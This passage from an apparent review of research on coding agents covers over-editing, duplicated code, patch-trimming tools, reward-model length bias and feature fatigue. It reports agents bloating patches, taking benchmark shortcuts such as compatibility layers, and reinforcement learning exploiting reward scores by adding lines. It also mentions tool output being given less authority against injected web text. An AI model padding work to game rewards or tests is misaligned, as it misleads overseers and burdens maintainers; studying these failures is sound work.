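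Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, looked more directly at the decision to reuse code. They gave four models 75 sequences of five tasks in existing Python projects and recorded whether each submission called the functions that a reference solution called. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the sequences contained at least one rewritten copy of an existing function, up from 13.8% after the first, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

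The share of sequences containing a duplicate can only rise as tasks are added, so that increase doesn't show that the agents' behaviour got worse. If every task carried the same 13.8% risk, about 52% of sequences would contain a duplicate after five tasks. The drop in how often agents reused their own earlier functions, from 84% on the second task to 69% on the fifth, is better evidence of decline. The agents had read almost all of those functions, so they weren't failing to find them.

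One model, Qwen3.7-plus, reused 29% of the relevant functions when given the full source of its earlier work, about the same as with no information (30%). It reused 68% when given a short list of what each function did, but the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for some of the difference.

Pull requests from real projects show the same pattern, though the comparisons are weaker. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared the new functions in each pull request with the project's existing functions and scored the pull request by the similarity of the closest match. In 617 pull requests to one project, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. A pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match, so agents could score higher simply by adding more functions.

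Agents do spend time on refactoring, but removing duplicates is seldom the stated aim. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 567 pull requests written with Claude Code focused more on refactoring, tests and documentation than those written by people. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 sets of changes that agents made to Java code, of which 3,907 announced a refactoring. A model classified 1.1% of these 3,907 as motivated by duplication, compared with 13.7% in an earlier survey of Microsoft developers. Some of the gap may come from the classifier, which put more than half of the agents' changes under "maintainability". The median change in the number of known design problems after refactoring was zero.

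### Sharing code too early

All of these measures count duplication as a fault, but programmers warn against removing it too soon. Metz writes in *The Wrong Abstraction* that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction." An abstraction here is shared code that replaces several separate cases. Trouble typically starts when a new requirement almost fits the shared function. A programmer adds a parameter and a branch to cover it, and the next programmer does the same. In the count above, *k* keeps rising after the merge, until the function is longer and harder to follow than the copies it replaced.

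Separating merged code is harder than merging duplicated code. Endler points out in *Repeat Yourself* that other parts of the program come to depend on the shared code, and the people who wrote it grow attached to it. Metz's remedy, quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Sandi Metz*, is to put the code back into every caller. Each caller can then drop the branches it never used.

Some programmers take this as advice to leave duplicates alone whenever they are unsure. Drapper, another programmer, calls that a grave mistake, because nobody can know whether an abstraction will suit future requirements, and one that fits present needs is as right as it can be. He seems correct, and his position is consistent with "You aren't gonna need it", which is also advice to design for what you know. But it doesn't resolve the tax example, where the two functions are identical today and a programmer who knows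 why each exists already has a reason to keep them apart.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also lists "unwarranted abstraction", meaning needless design layers in trivial tasks, among the failures of coding assistants. Agents that kept refactoring on request added far more classes and methods than they deleted. Duplication appears to be more common, but it is also much easier to count. A program can detect two similar blocks of code, whereas a bad abstraction may look tidy until someone has to change it.

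### Whether benchmarks reward the right choice

A few benchmarks reward correct deletions. CanItDelete gives no credit for disabling code instead of removing it, and RepoClean combines a count of deleted lines with tests that catch harmful deletions. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) plants design faults in clean code and scores agents on removing them. The best combination, Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50.34.

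Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, came closest to testing taste. They collected 100 large refactorings by human developers, which on average removed 1,415 lines and added 1,190. For each refactoring, they wrote rules to check whether the old patterns were gone and the new ones were present. A patch that breaks the project's tests scores zero. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but only 7.9% when given a few words about which part of the code to improve. One shortcut they saw was adding a small compatibility layer instead of updating hundreds of references to the old code.

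Asking GPT-5.2 to write a plan first raised its score to 15.1%. When it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the developers' solution picked the closest one, the score reached 20.6%. So the model could sometimes propose the developers' refactoring but fail to choose it. Matching one team's decision is a demanding standard, though, and the study doesn't report how a second group of developers would score when given the same few words.

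The available tests favour merging code. Kovačič and colleagues chose collections because they shared code, Ma and colleagues count a function as missed whenever the agent doesn't call it, and Orlanski and colleagues count every duplicated line as waste. An agent earns no credit on any of these measures for recognising that two similar routines should stay separate. Project histories could supply such cases, since developers sometimes split a shared function back into separate ones. Mixing those changes with successful mergers, all unlabelled, would test whether an agent can tell them apart.

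## Instructions and clean-up without retraining

A user can ask an agent for less code, and a team can trim the agent's patch afterwards. Neither step changes the underlying model. If a short request makes the model write less code and still do the job properly, the model already had the ability but didn't use it by default. A model that responds to the request by writing less even when the task needs more still lacks judgement.

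### One clause in the request

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of their repair request. Across the 50 model settings, average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added complexity fell by 27%. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, possibly because a smaller rewrite gives a model fewer chances to break working code.

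The clause made the biggest difference for the models that over-edited most. These results are for models with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Excess, ordinary request | Excess, with the clause | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71% → 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72% → 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82% → 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 86% → 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91% → 93% |

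GPT-5.5 with the clause still had about twice as much excess as Opus 4.7 without it, so the clause doesn't make up for a worse default.

Stronger wording reduced the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, the original clause reduced it from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a limit of three lines reduced it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed slightly above that of the ordinary request in all three cases. However, a three-line limit always leaves enough room in this benchmark because no repair needs more than two lines, whereas nobody knows the right limit for a real bug in advance.

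Zhu and colleagues conclude that models over-edit by default but are able to edit less. That seems right for small repairs. However, every one of their tasks called for a tiny edit, so a model that simply edited less, whatever the task, would also have scored better.

### Whether prompts work on whole repositories

Luo and colleagues are more pessimistic about prompts. They sorted 28 repair systems by the instructions their designers had written. Where the prompt explicitly asked for small changes, successful patches changed on average 209% more lines than the developers' patches. Where the prompt made no such request, they changed 191% more. Systems whose prompts only hinted at small changes did best, at 50% more.

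This comparison is weak evidence against prompting. The systems also differ in their models, tools and ways of working, and some designers may have added the instruction because their system wrote too much. The averages for the 28 systems include test files and scripts, which a request for a small fix may not affect. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, gave the same model the same bug with and without the clause, which isolates the effect of the wording. Prompting could still be less effective for repository work, since an agent makes many edits after it reads the request, but showing that would take a similar paired test.

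In a second, more informative experiment, Luo and colleagues took finished patches from four systems (Agentless, SWE-agent, Moatless and OpenHands) and prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make them more concise. Sonnet saw the bug report, the relevant code and the patch, but no test results. It shortened the patches a great deal. OpenHands' patches, for example, went from changing 127% more lines than the developers' patches to 8% more. But the number of tasks OpenHands solved fell from 359 to 330, and the other three systems each solved 30 to 44 fewer. So a prompt can shrink repository-level patches, but the model sometimes removes code that the fix needed.

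### When the instruction file and the code disagree

An instruction can also determine which conventions an agent follows. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. In one project, the file specified print for reporting messages, while every module used logging. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project. About 90% of their choices followed the file and 4% followed the code.

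The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the code when documentation and code disagree, and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91%. The tests passed in all 160 runs with the sentence, compared with 89% of runs without it.

In 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the code, and it nearly always followed the file anyway. The researchers attribute this to how the information reaches the model. Both tools insert the instruction file into a user message, whereas the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. On this account, the added sentence works because it is also an instruction. The explanation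 fits the results, although the experiment didn't vary how the file was delivered.

Following the existing code shows restraint because it avoids giving a project a second way of doing the same thing. But in all 40 projects, the outdated source was the file, not the code. If a team has just adopted logging and recorded the decision in the file, but has not yet converted the old modules, an agent given the same instruction to follow the code would keep writing print. FixedBench, by contrast, included cases where its instruction was unhelpful. In those cases, permission to stop also made agents leave broken code alone.

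### What Anthropic tells users and its own agent

Anthropic has published sample instructions against over-engineering for Claude Opus 4.5. The *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, as reproduced in an online prompt library, tells the model to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". It rules out clean-up around a bug fix, extra settings on a simple feature, and error handling for situations that can't arise. The reason, as summarised in prosperinai's newsletter *Official Claude Prompting*, is that Opus 4.5 tends to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested.

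These rules encourage the model to do less, but applying several of them takes judgement and knowledge of the particular system. One tells the model not to keep a compatibility layer when it "can just change the code". In the expenses application, that depends on whether the accountant's nightly script still uses the old export. A model also can't leave out handling for impossible input until it knows which input is impossible.

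Anthropic has since removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. It had found conflicting instructions within single requests, such as to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments. The result suggests that newer models need less direction to write working code. It is weaker evidence about restraint, which those evaluations may not have measured.

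### Giving the patch to a second model

Clean-up after generation has an advantage over an instruction because a working solution already exists, and the only remaining task is to find what can be removed. Luo and colleagues built a system for this called RECAP. It leaves the original agent unchanged and passes the agent's patch to a separate model, Qwen 3.5 27B, which they trained to write the same fix more concisely. Much of the training data consisted of concise developer patches that GPT-5.2 had bloated, with the originals as targets. Some examples were already concise, so that the model would learn to leave such patches unchanged.

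The refiner can consolidate code as well as delete it. One patch handled four connection settings with four nearly identical blocks, which the refiner replaced with a single loop.

Across the four systems, the average patch changed 242% more lines than the developer's before refinement and 4% more after, while the number of solved tasks rose from 1,300 to 1,328. The refiner broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, or 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. Luo and colleagues think excess code caused some of the original failures. A second attempt at a bug will also sometimes succeed where the first didn't, so the 7% is a better guide than the net gain to how safely RECAP trims.

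RECAP can avoid this damage by testing each refined patch and keeping the original if the new one fails. In the experiment, though, it used the benchmark's grading tests, which a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

Given the same input but no special training, the Qwen model reduced the average number of tasks solved per system from 325 to 293. It could shorten a patch but often removed parts that were needed. Supervised fine-tuning made the patches even shorter but lowered the average to 276. Adding direct preference optimization raised it to 332. Luo and colleagues say this last step taught the model not to cut too much, but it isn't obvious why it would, since the rejected examples they describe were longer than the developers' patches, not over-trimmed.

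### Searching through the agent's edits

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use a search instead of a second model. They take the record of an agent's run and divide its edits into rounds, each ending when the agent ran its tests. Their program then works backwards:

1. It removes one whole round of edits and reruns the tests. If they still pass and the patch is shorter, the removal stands.
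2. It does the same with all the remaining edits to one file at a time.
3. It does the same with each remaining edit, and stops when it can't remove any more.

Trying large groups first saves time. The method needed about half as many test runs as a standard technique that works only from the final patch, and one test of the Linux kernel takes about 30 minutes. In one repair of a kernel memory leak, the agent had changed 21 lines, and the program reduced them to the three the fix needed.

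On successful repairs of kernel crashes, TRIM removed 18% to 33% of the changed lines, depending on the agent. The only test was a script that reproduced the crash, so TRIM could also have removed useful code unrelated to the crash. A model judged whether the patches were equivalent to the developers' patches. For the worst-affected agent, the share of bugs with an equivalent patch fell from 21.5% to 20.4%.

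On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM relied on tests the agent had written and run. It removed 20% of the changed lines in pre-existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests, but TRIM had left 237 of them unchanged. Of the 93 it altered, 90 still passed, and 18 became identical to the developer's patch.

Mathai and colleagues also asked an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash to minimize the kernel patches, with access to the same tests. It did best when it saw the record of edits without the final patch, removing 11% to 13% of the lines. But between 26% and 45% of its attempts in that setting were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew. They tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one system's patches, and it removed 9% to 10%. The results suggest that these agents don't search thoroughly even when they have the tools, though this isn't quite a test of whether agents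 can minimize their own work, because some of the original patches came from stronger models.

Mathai and colleagues blame excess code on abandoned attempts that agents never clean up, whereas Goel and colleagues found that very little of it came from exploring or debugging. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Mathai and colleagues count a failed attempt at a solution as leftover code, while Goel and colleagues would usually label it as part of the fix. In the kernel results, TRIM made between a third and two thirds of its line cuts by removing whole rounds, depending on the agent. The other lines it cut were in rounds that also contained something necessary.

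Goel and colleagues also tried submitting each patch as it stood when the agent's own tests first passed. This removed only 2% of the code blocks, so with these newer agents most of the excess was already there by then.

### Pruning with tests or asking for an audit

Goel and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning up a patch without the benchmark's hidden tests. In the self-audit, they showed a model its finished patch and the bug report, and asked it to justify every change and drop any it couldn't. When the original model was no longer available, they used a closely related one. In pruning, a program undid one block of the patch at a time and left it out if the visible tests still passed.

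Recall is the share of the unneeded blocks that a method removes. Precision is the share of its removals that were unneeded. Both figures use Goel and colleagues' stricter check, which also compares behaviour with the developer's version.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Patches that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 67% | 40% | 87% |
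| Pruning with the agent's and the project's existing tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| Removing only what the audit and the second kind of pruning both drop | 27% | 68% | 98% |

The rows cover different sets of patches. The audit covered 6,345 patches, but pruning was possible on only 2,495, mainly because most of the other runs had no reusable test command. Requiring both methods to agree hardly improves on the audit alone and misses more.

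Pruning is also riskier than the 89% figure suggests. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had a single block of code, which the program never removes. All the broken patches were therefore among the other 1,027, about a quarter of which stopped working. TRIM broke only three of the 93 patches it altered on SWE-bench Verified. It checked removals against all the relevant tests the agent had run. It also can't split a single edit, so it has fewer chances to cut something useful. Either of these could explain the gap, as could differences in the agents and models.

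The audit gives better evidence of what models can recognise. The models dropped only 2.6% of the blocks that the task's tests required. Among the other blocks, they dropped 15% of those that behaved like the developer's version and 41% of those that added behaviour that version lacked. Random cuts would have removed all three kinds at about the same rate.

### A missing default and a missing ability

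Both are missing, to different degrees. The default is the larger problem in small repairs, where adding one clause to the instructions removed a third of the excess and slightly more repairs worked. The audit suggests the same for larger patches, since models wrote code that they couldn't justify when asked. A tool could ask the model to justify its code before every submission, so the developer wouldn't have to remember to.

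Models have this ability only in part. They kept 59% of the unrequested behaviour in the audit. When Luo and colleagues asked for shorter patches, models without special training cut code that the fix depended on. Some of the behaviour kept in the audit may have been worth keeping, since a developer's choice isn't the only reasonable one, but the broken patches were errors.

Better searching would solve only part of this. Excess code is easy to remove once someone has identified it. When Goel and colleagues removed every block that their stricter check had marked as unneeded, all at once, 99.8% of the patches still passed. But most of the pruning mistakes involved behaviour that no visible test exercised, so a more thorough search with the same tests would repeat them. To avoid them, an agent has to work out what the user wants beyond what the tests check, and sometimes it can only find out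 by asking.

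## What human preferences say about simplicity

An agent can't determine from tests whether a user wants an extra option, but people can compare two answers and say which they prefer. Developers of language models collect many of these choices and train models on them. Whether this teaches restraint depends on what the raters like and how many of an answer's later drawbacks they can see when they choose.

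### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With a two-point gap, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if the rater chose the other one.

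Raters' preference for long answers affects the scores like any other preference. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of working repairs, one 20 lines long and the other 60, and choose the longer one 65 times. If length is the only consistent difference, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(65/35), or about 0.62 points. Spread evenly over the 40 extra lines, that is about 0.015 points per line.

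Now suppose that, among repairs of equal length, raters prefer a working repair to a broken one 90% of the time. That preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. A broken repair with 142 extra lines would then score the same as a working one. No rater made that judgment or saw a pair that far apart in length. Reinforcement learning will still exploit the scores, because adding lines is easier than fixing a hard bug. Real reward models are neural networks and can value some lines more than others, but they also have to score answers unlike any the raters saw.

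### Correcting for length

Length bias in chat models was well known by 2023, and in 2024 the public leaderboards AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena began correcting for it. A common method splits the score into quality *q* and a term for length *ℓ*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - q_B) + w(\ell_A - \ell_B)]}}$$

The developer fits both parts to the raters' choices, then drops the length term and ranks answers by *q* alone. In the example, the fitted *w* is 0.015 per line, and the 20-line and 60-line repairs get equal scores.

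This correction can remove a sensible preference along with a bad one. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 pairs the extra lines handle a case the user needs, and raters choose the longer repair in 45 of them. In the other 50 the extra lines are padding, and raters choose the longer repair in only 20. The total is still 65. These raters like useful code and mildly dislike padding, but unless *q* accounts for usefulness, the correction treats their choices as a preference for length.

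Even a perfect correction for length only stops length from affecting the score. It can't distinguish a ten-line check that the program needs from a ten-line setting that nobody requested. To reward restraint, the scores have to reflect what the lines are for.

### Where model judges and developers differ

Comparing answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges against choices users made while programming. It used about 500 pairs of responses from each of three settings: completions users inserted into their own files, edits to code users had highlighted, and answers in a chat window. The judges included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models built for judging, and two reward models.

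Many judges changed their choice when the two answers swapped places. Leaving those cases out, the best judge in each setting still did only moderately well at predicting the user's choice, where guessing would score 50%:

| Setting | Best judge | Majority of other people |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68% | 83% |
| Edits | 56% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% | 70% |

The figures for people come from only 30 examples per setting, so the differences between the columns are uncertain. The figures do suggest that each choice is partly personal. On edits, the majority disagreed with the user in 10 of 30 cases, so a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would still have been wrong about the user's choice in those 10.

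To learn why judges and users disagreed, the researchers listed ten qualities for each setting, drawn partly from differences GPT-4o identified and partly from engineers' explanations of their own choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality. The researchers fitted one set of weights for these qualities to the users' choices and a separate set to each judge's. This method is close to a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its qualities.

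In chat, judges gave more weight than users to detailed explanations of the code, although the judges were told not to let length influence them. Telling a judge to ignore length evidently doesn't make it weigh explanations as users do. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones, but the measurement shows only a difference between the two groups, not which length either prefers.

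None of the 35 statistically significant gaps between a judge and the users concerned conciseness. This is mildly encouraging, but the analysis would also find no gap if judges and users shared a preference for longer code.

Some of the other gaps between model judges and users bear on over-engineering. When judging completions, OpenAI's o3-mini and a small reward model called GRM-Gemma gave more weight than users did to flexible code that handles varied inputs. Skywork Critic, a model built for judging, overvalued modular and abstract design in both edits and chat. In one example edit, the user preferred the version with less error handling and more comments, while the judge preferred the other. A coding model trained on such verdicts could learn to add safeguards and layers that its users don't want.

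Users didn't always want less, though. In one completion task, the code had to calculate, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a stock price no higher than that day's. One answer used a single loop for every day. The other wrote out the first day's result separately and started the loop on the second day. Five of eight judges chose the single loop, but the user chose the more explicit version. Mittal and colleagues see a similar pattern in edits, where they think judges reward minimal changes and users welcome clearer code. But they mostly measured plain names and comments there, so the result doesn't show that users wanted larger edits.

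A gap found in a single judge is weak evidence, because 13 judges and 30 qualities make 390 comparisons, and about 20 would look significant by chance. Some gaps appeared in several judges, which is more convincing, but all the judges were compared with the same estimate of what users value. An error in that estimate would look like a shared fault in the judges. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

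### How far experts agree

Raters with more expertise might give a clearer signal. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ mainly in one respect: how many comments they have, how far they split the work into functions, how readable they are, or how much time and memory they need. Each pair went to three raters from a pool of 73 people with a background in software engineering, who scored it from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

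Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If they had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts agreed most on readability (an average difference of 1.49) and least on comments (1.93), followed by the use of separate functions (1.81). Agreement was clearly weak, although the comparison with random ratings is rough because the experts didn't use all six numbers equally often.

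One pair was two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. The second version had a comment on almost every step, including one explaining that the function returns 0 if *n* is 1. One expert strongly preferred the version with more comments, and the other two leaned clearly toward the one with fewer.

The study probably overstates how much experts would disagree at work. The programs were short exercises with no surrounding project, so each expert had to imagine one. Dense comments might suit a tutorial but clutter a company's code. In a separate survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 software engineers confirmed that such choices depend on what the project requires. Also, the heavily commented and more modular versions came from CodeGemma-7B, an older, small model, so some experts may have disliked its particular comments and functions more than the general approach.

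The result on separate functions matters most for a model learning restraint, because needless functions and layers are a common form of excess. If experts can't agree on whether to split up a short program, a model will learn little from their average rating.

The researchers also asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions and, separately, between two programs that fitted those descriptions. A model that prefers the description of minimal commenting should also pick the program with fewer comments. GPT-5 mini's two choices matched in 25% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's in 35%. Guessing would produce a match about half the time, so these three models usually chose code that contradicted their stated preference. Qwen3-8B's choices matched in 90% of cases, but mostly because it favoured the option in the same position regardless of content. A model's stated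 preferences are therefore weak evidence of which code it will choose.

Some disagreements between models and experts are less clearly errors. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, GPT-5 mini strongly preferred a short, slow function over a faster one that also calculated two coefficients the problem hadn't asked for. Mokhova and colleagues say the model relied on assumptions from outside the question. But the question was which program the rater would choose in daily work, and it is reasonable to prefer one that leaves out unrequested calculations.

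### Training a model to prefer simpler code

A developer can avoid disagreement among raters by using a formula to choose the better answer. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, so no person rated their pairs, despite the title. They started with 4,500 programming problems and collected 120,833 solutions by people and models that passed the tests. For each problem, they paired the solution with the lowest cyclomatic complexity against the one with the highest. For conciseness, they paired the shortest solution with the longest. This gave about 3,400 pairs for each goal.

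They trained six small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, and gave each 500 new problems with five attempts at every problem. The reference for "simpler" or "shorter" was a solution supplied with the problem. These are the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

| Training | Passing answers that were simpler | Problems with a simpler passing answer | Passing answers that were shorter | Problems with a shorter passing answer |
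|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.6% | 43% | 11.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 22.8% | 95% | 17.0% |
| DPO | 63% | 18.6% | 50% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 98% | 20.4% | 98% | 18.2% |

The change didn't come only from giving up on hard problems. Fine-tuning on low-complexity solutions raised the share of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts from 20.8% to at least 22.8%. The second figure is a minimum because it counts only problems with an answer that was both correct and simpler. Some of this gain probably came from practice on correct solutions in general, since fine-tuning on examples chosen for correctness alone raised the share to 27.0%.

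DPO on its own had less effect, and the way it works may explain why. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to scores taken from the language model itself:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is that probability before DPO began, and β is a constant. Training can widen the gap between two answers' scores without making the preferred answer more likely.

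Yin and colleagues illustrate this with three answers. Suppose a model gives a small patch 30% of the time, a bloated patch 20% of the time and a third patch 50% of the time. The training data only ranks the small patch above the bloated one. DPO can satisfy that ranking by changing the probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80%. This eliminates the bloated patch, but it also makes the small one rarer and favors a third patch that nobody has compared with anything. In the real training runs they tracked, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, which may be why doing it first helped.

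The experiment shows that small models readily learn to write simpler and shorter code for problems of a familiar kind. It doesn't show that they learn taste, because the simpler solution won in every complexity pair and the shorter one won in every conciseness pair, so a model could do well by always writing less. The shortest correct answer to a competition problem also isn't necessarily one that a colleague would want to maintain. Adding pairs in which the longer answer should win would help, but choosing those winners would again require human judgement.

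### Judging before and after use

People's preferences also depend on whether they have used the product yet. In 2005, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust described how people choose products with many features and then find them tiresome to use, an effect they called feature fatigue.

According to AcaWiki's summary, the first study in *Feature Fatigue* found that people expected products with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still favoured them. Expertise made no difference. In the second study, people picked features for their own product and again expected each addition to make it harder to use. The third compared people's judgements of products with few, moderate and many features before and after use. After using the products, people gave more weight to ease of use and less to capability.

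*Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006) reports that 66% of people choosing from features alone preferred the model with the most. In a later study, where people tried out virtual video players, a smaller majority, 56%, preferred a simpler model. Because these were separate studies, we can't tell from the figures how many individuals changed their minds. *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* (MIT Sloan Management Review) describes a more direct comparison. People were initially more inclined to choose a player with 21 features than one with seven, but after a series of tasks, those who had used the 21-feature player were less satisfied and less likely to choose it again.

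Thompson, Hamilton and Rust also built a mathematical model of how many features a company should put in a product. If the company picks the number that attracts the most first-time buyers, it includes too many, and the best number falls as future sales become more important. A developer who trains a language model on people's first impressions could make the same mistake.

A follow-up by Hamilton and Thompson suggests that the effect of trying a product wears off quickly. *Direct and indirect product experiences* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007) reports that people tried two virtual music players, and most preferred the one that was easier to use but held fewer songs. Two weeks later, the same people read descriptions of the two players and preferred the one with more songs, even though they had already tried it and found it harder to use.

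In the same research, some people who hadn't used the products did an exercise that made them think about how they would accomplish a goal. Afterward, their preferences were indistinguishable from those of people who had used the products. More detailed product descriptions didn't eliminate the difference.

### Whether raters resemble buyers

A person who compares two patches for a few minutes is in some ways like a shopper judging a product by its box. The patch with more options looks more capable, and the rater won't have to maintain it. *Less Is More, Until It Isn't* (Miller, 2015), a dissertation on consumer choice, lists other reasons buyers choose too many features, such as overestimating how often they will use them. Programmers who add features before they are needed make much the same error.

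Miller also found the opposite effect for experiences such as holidays, where people preferred fewer activities beforehand than they did afterwards. He attributes this to people worrying in advance about the time each activity will take, which they can't get back. This suggests that people choose too much when they overlook what an option will require of them, and too little when they are thinking about it.

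Raters of code could favour too much of it or too little. Someone who runs the program and sees a working export button doesn't notice 60 extra lines, but someone who has to read them all may mark down a check that would have prevented a fault next year. Zhu and colleagues' three developers strongly favoured small repairs, but they were asked which repair was easier to review, so they had the effort of reading in mind.

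The users in Mittal and colleagues' completion data are closer to owners than to shoppers, because they put the chosen code into their own files, but they still chose it before they had to change it. Hiring programmers with years of maintenance experience as raters may not solve this if past experience loses its influence on their judgements, as it did for the people who had tried the music players.

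The exercise from the follow-up study suggests a fix that would take raters little time. Before comparing two patches for the expenses application, a rater could describe step by step how to add a currency field to each. The rater could also make the change, though that would take longer. The feature-fatigue experiments used consumer products, so we don't know whether this would change programmers' preferences, but a developer could test it by randomly assigning raters to do the exercise or skip it.

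### Simplicity that people can see

The feature-fatigue experiments give reason to doubt that restraint is easier to learn from interfaces, even though a rater can see a crowded screen at a glance. The virtual players in those experiments were interfaces, and people in the first study expected the ones with more features to be harder to use but chose them anyway.

Counting the controls on a screen can't reliably replace human ratings. In a study described in the McCombs School of Business' *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'*, people who rated products such as smart-home systems expected a product to be harder to use when its features had little in common or depended heavily on one another. Ten similar switches may therefore be easier to use than five controls that affect each other.

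Some faults appear only in use. CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue* describes a Mercedes-Benz key that stored its owner's seat position. A driver who borrowed a spouse's key got the spouse's settings and couldn't get back to their own. A picture of the car would not reveal this problem, since the feature adds no clutter to the dashboard. Mercedes-Benz eventually removed more than 600 electronic functions from its cars.

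A vote between two screenshots is still useful for judging layout and legibility. Contrast and spacing was one of the qualities Mittal and colleagues used to assess edits, and no judge differed significantly from users on it. Asking people to complete a task with each version before they vote would be a better way to learn whether an interface has too many features. On the expenses application's reports page, for instance, they could export last month's travel costs. Someone who has just looked through three export options can better judge whether the page needs all of them.

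### Whose taste the model learns

When raters disagree, a single reward model learns a compromise that may suit none of them. Suppose 60 of 100 programmers always prefer one plain function and 40 always prefer three small ones. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the plain function higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if all 100 programmers were nearly indifferent and each chose the plain function six times in ten, so you can't tell from the scores whether raters are divided or unsure. If training then pushes hard toward the higher score, the trained model will write the plain function for everyone, including the 40 who never want it.

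The majority also depends on who rates the most pairs. In Mokhova and colleagues' study, 27 of the 73 experts rated about 176 pairs each, and the other 46 rated about 89 each. A model trained by weighting all the ratings equally would get more than half of its training data from just over a third of the experts.

Some of this disagreement would disappear if the data recorded what kind of project each rating was for. A rater who wants many comments in teaching material and few in a company's code is consistent, but the ratings look contradictory without that context. With it, a model could learn that the right number of comments depends on the setting. It could also look at how a project's programmers usually split up their functions and follow their practice.

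When two people on the same project still disagree, averaging their views is a poor way to decide. The view of the person who will maintain the code should count for more, and that person is often neither the one who requested the change nor a rater paid to compare answers. Maintainers' decisions about which pull requests to merge reflect that person's taste more closely than requesters' or raters' preferences do.

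## What code reviewers accept and reject

When a pull request adds an export button to the expenses application, the tests can confirm that the button produces a file, but not that the page already has an export menu, that the new code repeats an existing function, or that the patch renames a dozen variables for no reason. Reviewers look for these problems because somebody on the project will have to maintain the code. They also check things that have little to do with restraint, such as whether the new tests would fail if the button broke, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch did too much.

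Programmers have long advised each other to keep changes small. The earlier research reviewed in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) supports this advice better for speed than for acceptance. One study of GitHub projects found that shorter pull requests got faster reviews, and a study of a Shopify project also found that size affected review time. In the Linux kernel, patch size was related to review time but not to integration time. Mozilla's developers felt that size was the most important factor in both review time and the decision, although large size alone was not a reason for rejection. Reviewers may also catch more in a small patch because they have less to keep in mind, but these results don't cover review quality.

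### METR's test with maintainers

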